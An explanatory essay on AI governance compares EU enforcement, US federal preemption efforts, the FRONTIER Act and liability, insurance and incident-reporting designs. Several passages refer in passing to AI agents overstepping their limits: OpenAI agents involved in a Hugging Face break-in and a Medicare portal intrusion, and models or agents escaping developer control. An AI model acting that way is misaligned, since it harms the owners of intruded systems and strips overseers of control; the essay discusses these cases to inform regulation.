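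Lawmakers chose more centralized enforcement for the most powerful AI. Under the AI Act, only the Commission, through its AI Office, can enforce the duties on general-purpose models. The 2026 amendments extend the office's sole authority to many AI products whose developer also made the underlying model, and to AI inside the largest platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for some areas, including law enforcement and financial institutions, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*.

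This prevents a company from being overseen by one slow national regulator because of where it put its headquarters. It also removes the second opinion that raised Facebook's fine. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act on one of these products, the office has up to four months to say whether it will. If it declines, the national authority can't itself enforce the act against the developer.

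### What uniformity cures

European experience helps separate the problems that come from having many laws from those that would remain under one.

| Problem | Effect of a single law | European example |
|---|---|---|
| Rights depend on where a person lives | Removes most of the difference | The GDPR gives the same basic rights everywhere, but countries set the age at which children can consent to online services anywhere from 13 to 16 |
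| Companies choose a lenient place | They can no longer choose the law, but may still choose the regulator | Ireland leads cases against many large technology companies |
| The rules omit a harm | The gap remains, but one amendment closes it everywhere | General-purpose models; sexualised images |
| Enforcers are too few or too slow | No improvement without more resources or better procedures | Many countries were late in setting up AI authorities |
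| Lawmakers make a mistake or delay | The effects reach everyone | The postponement of high-risk rules applied in all 27 countries, while Colorado's delays affected only Colorado |

Several regulators can also enforce a single law. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's privacy regulator used the GDPR to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked the service there. The GDPR has no rules written for chatbots, but its general requirements, such as having a legal basis for using personal data, were broad enough to apply. OpenAI restored access in late April after adding privacy notices and an age check. It also let people across Europe object to the use of their data for training.

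The Italian regulator could act alone because OpenAI had no main office in the EU. It noticed a possible problem and had grounds to act under a law that already covered the whole EU, and OpenAI changed its practices well beyond Italy. In February 2024 OpenAI made its Irish subsidiary responsible for European users' data, which gave Ireland's regulator the lead in later cases.

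## Proposals to replace or connect the separate rules

A proposal to fix the patchwork would help with hard-to-foresee harms if it covered harms nobody has named yet, worked across borders, and raised the expected penalty enough to change what companies do. The most prominent US federal proposals began instead as attempts to stop states from regulating AI.

### Federal attempts to displace state AI laws

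In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Trump administration has since tried three measures.

| Measure | What it does | Force in law |
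|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Stops states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years | Would have displaced state law if Congress had passed it |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Creates a Justice Department task force to sue states, and withholds some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws | Binds federal agencies, not states |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | None, because it is a recommendation |
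| FTC's proposed policy statement, July 2026 | Argues that federal consumer law already displaces some state AI laws | Guidance that courts need not follow |

An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this one relies on lawsuits and conditions on broadband funding. The task force has to persuade a judge, and the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on California's pork law makes it hard to win just by showing that a state law burdens companies elsewhere. States can also argue that only Congress may attach new conditions to the funding.

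Pressure can work without legal force, though. Broadband Breakfast reports that Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 act, and that the state replaced it before any court ruled. Colorado had already postponed the act once before the order, so the lawsuits were not the only reason the state replaced it. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a law on the most advanced AI, but the bill died in the state Senate after a letter from the administration, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

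The FTC bases its statement on its power to ban deception. Users expect accurate answers from an AI system, so a company may deceive them if it secretly steers the answers towards another goal. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains that, on this theory, steering answers can be deceptive even when done to comply with a state law. A state law that requires such steering would therefore conflict with federal law and be "impliedly preempted" (FTC, 2026).

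The last step is the weakest. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the policy's target as companies that distort answers towards *undisclosed* objectives. If secrecy makes the practice deceptive, a company could obey both laws by telling users about the adjustment. The digital rights group EFF (2026) objected that the agency can't displace state laws that Congress has not overridden. The FTC's main example was Colorado's original act, which the state had replaced almost seven weeks earlier.

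The moratorium would have set a ceiling without creating any federal duties. Suppose AI-specific and general laws together have an 80% chance of covering a new harm, and enforcement succeeds 70% of the time. In the running example, the $4 million precaution then saves the company about $4.5 million, so the company takes it. If a ceiling removes the AI-specific laws and coverage falls to 50%, the saving drops to $2.8 million and the company skips the precaution.

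The gap would also have widened as new harms came to light, because states couldn't have used AI laws against them until 2035. AI Now Institute's *Resist Industry-Written Federal Standards* argues that weak federal standards can have the same effect as a moratorium if they block stricter state ones.

### The duties in the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that offered federal duties in exchange for displacing state laws. The displacement would have lasted three years and covered state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, Roll Call (2026) reported. Liberals and some conservatives objected. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

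Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. It imposes greater duties on larger developers.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
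| Large frontier | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, and report risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Also hire a licensed verifier to judge, at least every six months, whether its safeguards are adequate |

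Under the bill, a model's safeguards would be adequate if its expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. The secretary of commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of 90 days. A company that ignored a suspension order could be fined up to $10 million a day.

The bill would handle some unforeseen problems better than California's SB 53. It would require companies to report any loss of control over a frontier model, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in if its agents were running on a frontier model. A verifier would have to file a new report within seven days of finding that a model's unexpected abilities had made an earlier assessment wrong.

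But most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a listed kind. A harm that builds up slowly among millions of users would fall outside this definition. Dangers from models trained with less computing than the 10²⁶ threshold would also be excluded. The new under secretary of commerce in charge of the system could raise this threshold but not lower it to keep up with more efficient training.

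The bill's fines are much larger than California's, at up to $1 million for each day of a violation. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare intrusion 29 days after recording it. If the bill had been in force and covered the intrusion, taking that long to tell the Commerce Department would have put OpenAI 26 days past the deadline and at risk of a fine of up to $26 million. The bill would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia. State attorneys general could ask to receive incident reports and sue over violations, but the bill gives foreign governments no such role.

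Enforcement may be weak despite the large fines. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a LessWrong post, points out that the June draft authorised $100 million a year for three years and higher pay for technical experts, while the July bill authorises neither. The July bill also drops whistleblower protection. Employees could still report an incident through a confidential channel, but *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, another LessWrong post, notes that they could lose their jobs for it. Their reports would often be the only way for outsiders to learn about a problem inside a laboratory.

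### Ceiling or floor

In return for these duties, the July bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of how developers manage catastrophic risks, outside audits of that work, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. Unlike the June draft, the bill sets no end date.

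States would keep the power to enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers, to regulate the businesses and people who use AI, to protect minors, and to set rules for state governments' own use of AI. California could still sue OpenAI under its unfair competition and nuisance laws, and the parts of the companion chatbot laws that protect minors would stay in force.

Read literally, though, the ban on state rules is wider than the federal duties. The duties apply only to frontier models, while the ban covers state reporting of incidents involving any "AI model", and its definition of a developer has no minimum size. On that reading, if a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the federal threshold, escaped its developer's control, the federal law would not require a report and no state could. Capable models can fall below the threshold. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic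 disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 did. A court might read the ban more narrowly because its headings refer to "frontier AI".

On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a proposal to make the federal standard a floor instead of a ceiling, but she has not released the full text. The proposal would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal standard and override weaker ones. This would close the gap for smaller models, because a state reporting rule is more protective than no rule and would therefore remain in force.

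Someone would still have to decide which law is more protective when each is stricter in some respect. California gives companies 15 days to report most incidents and protects whistleblowers, while the federal bill gives companies three days but does not protect whistleblowers. If courts compared the laws as a whole, people would lose either the shorter deadline or the whistleblower protection. Comparing them provision by provision would keep both, but companies would have to follow parts of two laws.

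The main groups in this dispute disagree more about who should oversee AI than about whether it needs oversight. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reported on a panel in Washington on 1 December where all three speakers wanted more oversight of AI. Matt Schruers, who leads the technology trade group CCIA, said the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach". He pointed to laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the data they can use to do so, and warned that small firms might withdraw from states with difficult rules.

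Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to Congress and keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud with the states. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘Humans must stay in control’* that the National Governors Association had proposed a similar division in November. Fiefia also criticised a three-year ban on state rules, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". That objection applies more strongly to the July bill's open-ended ban than to the June draft.

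Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts settle direct conflicts between state and federal rules. OpenAI's broadly similar proposal, "reverse federalism", would have Congress write recent and pending state laws into a federal law, according to Khan (2026) in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. How well this would protect people depends on which state laws Congress chose and whether states could still pass stronger ones.

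CCIA's complaint about conflicting rules is stronger than its economic estimate. The group's chief economist calculated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, based on CCIA's own assumptions. A strict national law might also slow adoption, so much of the gain may come from lighter regulation rather than from a single set of rules.

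LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no formal action since the House referred the bill to two committees in July. The bill will lapse in early January, when the current Congress ends. Democrats will control the next House, so a new version is more likely to set a federal minimum standard, although the president could veto it.

### Four designs that need less foresight

Even with a federal floor, most specific rules would cover only harms that a legislature had thought of. Other designs depend less on prediction.

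| Design | Does it cover harms not yet named? | Does it work across borders? | Does it raise the expected penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General duty of care | Yes, if a careful company could have found them | Only if the enforcer can reach the company | Yes, even before anyone gets hurt |
| Regulator that can define new violations | Only after someone notices them | Only if the regulator can reach the company | Not for the first company, but for later ones |
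| Strict liability with compulsory insurance | Yes, if victims can trace them to the company | Partly, if a country makes insurance a condition of sale | Yes, including for companies with little money |
| Shared incident reports | They reveal new harms but don't prohibit them | Yes, if foreign authorities receive them | Yes, by making detection more likely |

**A general duty of care.** Britain used a general duty to replace a patchwork of workplace safety laws. In 1972 a committee under Lord Robens found nine groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of regulations, which seven inspectorates enforced. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 required employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". An employer can break this law by creating a risk, even if nobody gets hurt. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of London's Science Museum because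 legionella bacteria from its cooling system could have reached passers-by, and prosecutors did not have to show that anybody had breathed them in.

The act also makes enforcement easier by requiring an accused employer to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. The number of employees killed at work fell from 651 in 1974 to fewer than 150 a year in the mid-2020s. But Britain lost most of its mines and heavy industry over the same period, so the act can explain only part of the fall.

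A similar duty of reasonable care on AI developers could have covered companion chatbots and escaping agents before any statute mentioned them. But nobody has settled what reasonable care means for a new kind of model, and companies might respond with too much caution or too little, as Calfee and Craswell's analysis of vague standards suggests. Britain reduces this uncertainty in workplace safety law with official codes of practice. An employer that doesn't follow a code has to show that it complied with the law in some other way. However, codes describe known dangers, so they give the least guidance on unfamiliar ones.

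One proposal is to let a regulator define new violations. American drug law provides an example. Chemists can alter a banned drug slightly so that it no longer matches the list in the statute. Since 1984, the attorney general has been able to ban a new substance temporarily to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. In 2018, the Drug Enforcement Administration used this power to ban a whole class of chemicals related to fentanyl, including some that nobody had yet made.

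A fast ban can deter a harmful practice by making it unprofitable. Suppose a practice costs $10 million to develop and earns $1 million a month. The company gains $26 million if a legislature takes three years to ban it, but loses $4 million if a regulator bans it in six months. A company that expects the quick ban therefore has no reason to start. But a new rule normally applies only to later conduct, so it does not punish whoever caused the first harm.

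Opponents object that unelected officials would create offences. The Supreme Court allowed temporary drug bans in 1991, partly because Congress had limited when the attorney general could impose them. It has since become less tolerant of broad agency powers. In 2022 it required agencies to have clear authority from Congress for decisions of major economic and political significance, and in 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. Congress could reduce the legal risk by making the power narrow and temporary, like the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act, but a narrow power would cover fewer unforeseen harms.

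**Strict liability with compulsory insurance.** Strict liability can cover harms that a company could not have foreseen, but it has little effect on a company that can't pay. Insurance gives victims someone else to collect from. It can also restore the incentive to take care if the insurer checks a company's precautions. In the running example, a premium equal to expected claims would be $10 million without the precaution and $2 million with it, so the company would save money by spending $4 million on the precaution.

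Some disasters would be too large to insure. In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award extra damages when a smaller accident shows that a company had risked a disaster. Suppose a disaster would cause $100 billion of harm, the company could pay only $10 billion, and 50 smaller accidents occur for every disaster. Courts could cover the other $90 billion by adding $1.8 billion to the damages in each smaller case.

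Insurers may refuse to provide the cover. They have no past losses to help them price a harm that has never happened, and a fault in one popular model could bring thousands of claims at once. Since January 2026, standard American policy forms have let insurers exclude generative AI from general business liability cover. If the law required insurance that nobody would sell, the requirement would amount to a ban. Requiring only a low minimum of cover would avoid that problem but leave the largest harms uncovered.

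**Shared incident reports.** Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise them for unintentional violations that they report promptly. International aviation rules also require the country where an accident happens to notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built. A comparable rule for AI would require a government that receives an incident report to alert any other country affected. It would also make it easier for authorities in Buzbee's regulatory commons to act, because they would not each have to discover the problem themselves.

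Companies need a reason to report incidents. Suppose a company that reports an incident pays a $5 million penalty, while one that hides it has a 20% chance of paying $20 million. Hiding costs $4 million on average, so the company stays quiet. If the authority halves the penalty for companies that report, reporting costs $2.5 million and becomes the cheaper option.

That discount also reduces the penalty for causing an incident, which is the main objection to leniency. A duty that begins when a company learns of an incident can also discourage the company from looking for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion after reviewing its agents' past runs, and a company that had never done such a review would have had nothing to report. A reporting law would therefore work better if companies also had a duty to monitor their agents.

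### Joint action by the states

State attorneys general can act together without a new statute. In the earlier example of ten states that each charge only for harm to their own residents, the company takes the precaution if at least nine states pursue the company, and a joint case can include that many states. A joint case can also cover unfamiliar harms, because every state has a broad consumer protection law.

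The largest example of joint action by states is the tobacco litigation. Mississippi sued the cigarette companies in 1994, and by the end of 1998 every state had settled, 46 of them in one agreement worth about $206 billion over 25 years. But doctors had known for decades that smoking caused cancer, so this is weak evidence that states can respond quickly to a new harm. On AI, a coalition of states subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026).

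States can also fail to form a coalition because they want different things. CBS News' *Can states try to regulate AI technology?* (2026) covered an attempt by Florida's attorney general to stop OpenAI from developing its products until a court finds them safe. Few other states may want to go that far.

States that want a lasting arrangement can sign an interstate compact, which is a contract between them. More than 40 states belong to a compact whose joint commission sets standards for life insurance and similar products and approves the products for all members. An AI compact could create one expert body to update rules and receive incident reports. But every member would have to pass the same text, and Congress would have to consent if the compact increased the states' power and weakened the federal government's.

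A compact's commission may also lack the power to override its members' statutes. Congress had not approved the insurance compact, and in 2020 Colorado's supreme court held that the compact's commission could not override a Colorado statute. An AI commission could face the same problem whenever one of its rules conflicted with a member's older law.

### Recognition and compensation across borders

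Under mutual recognition, authorities keep their own laws but accept each other's approvals. An audit that satisfied California, for example, could also satisfy New York or France. This saves companies money, but it can make oversight worse. If two independent reviewers each miss a flaw 20% of the time, both miss it only 4% of the time. If the second authority accepts the first review instead of doing its own, the chance of missing the flaw is 20%. Companies would also tend to choose the most lenient reviewer unless the authorities agreed on minimum standards.

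Recognition can help victims more directly when it includes a promise to pay. Under Europe's green card system, which began in 1953, insurance bought at home is valid in other member countries. If a visiting driver causes a crash, a bureau in the victim's country handles the claim and recovers the money from the driver's insurer or home bureau, so the victim does not have to pursue a company abroad. A country could require foreign AI developers to join a similar scheme before selling there, but the requirement would not reach a developer that gives its model away online.

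Nuclear treaties from the 1960s make the operator of a nuclear plant liable without proof of fault and exclude claims against its suppliers, so victims don't have to work out which company made the faulty part. The operator must have insurance or other financial security. One country's courts hear the claims, and the other member countries enforce the judgments. A later treaty, in force since 2015, adds an international fund and reserves half of it for victims outside the country where the accident happened.

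In 2024, Cristian Trout proposed a similar approach for AI, under which the developer of a frontier model would be solely liable for a defined class of serious incidents. This would address the supply-chain problem Tran described and could cover kinds of accidents nobody had predicted. A cap on liability, which most nuclear schemes have, would weaken the developer's incentive to take care. If a precaution cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident from 0.2% to 0.1%, expected harm falls by $10 million. With liability capped at $1 billion, the developer's expected liability falls by only $1 million.

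Pooling the costs can restore some of that incentive. In the United States, if a nuclear accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the country's reactors have to contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. Each owner therefore has a reason to worry about the others' safety. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the owners created an institute to inspect one another's plants. Leading AI developers could have a similar interest in checking each other if they shared the costs of any harm one of them caused.

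The comparison with nuclear power has limits. Reactors are few, licensed and hard to move, and instruments can detect a release of radiation. People can copy an AI model across borders in minutes, and victims may not know that the model caused their losses. Nuclear compensation treaties also bind only the countries that join them. The Soviet Union belonged to none of them when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and it paid nothing to foreign victims.

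International commitments on AI are much weaker so far. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They did not agree on deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The alerts could still shorten delays like the one over the Medicare portal, if companies judge an incident serious enough to share and tell the affected country.
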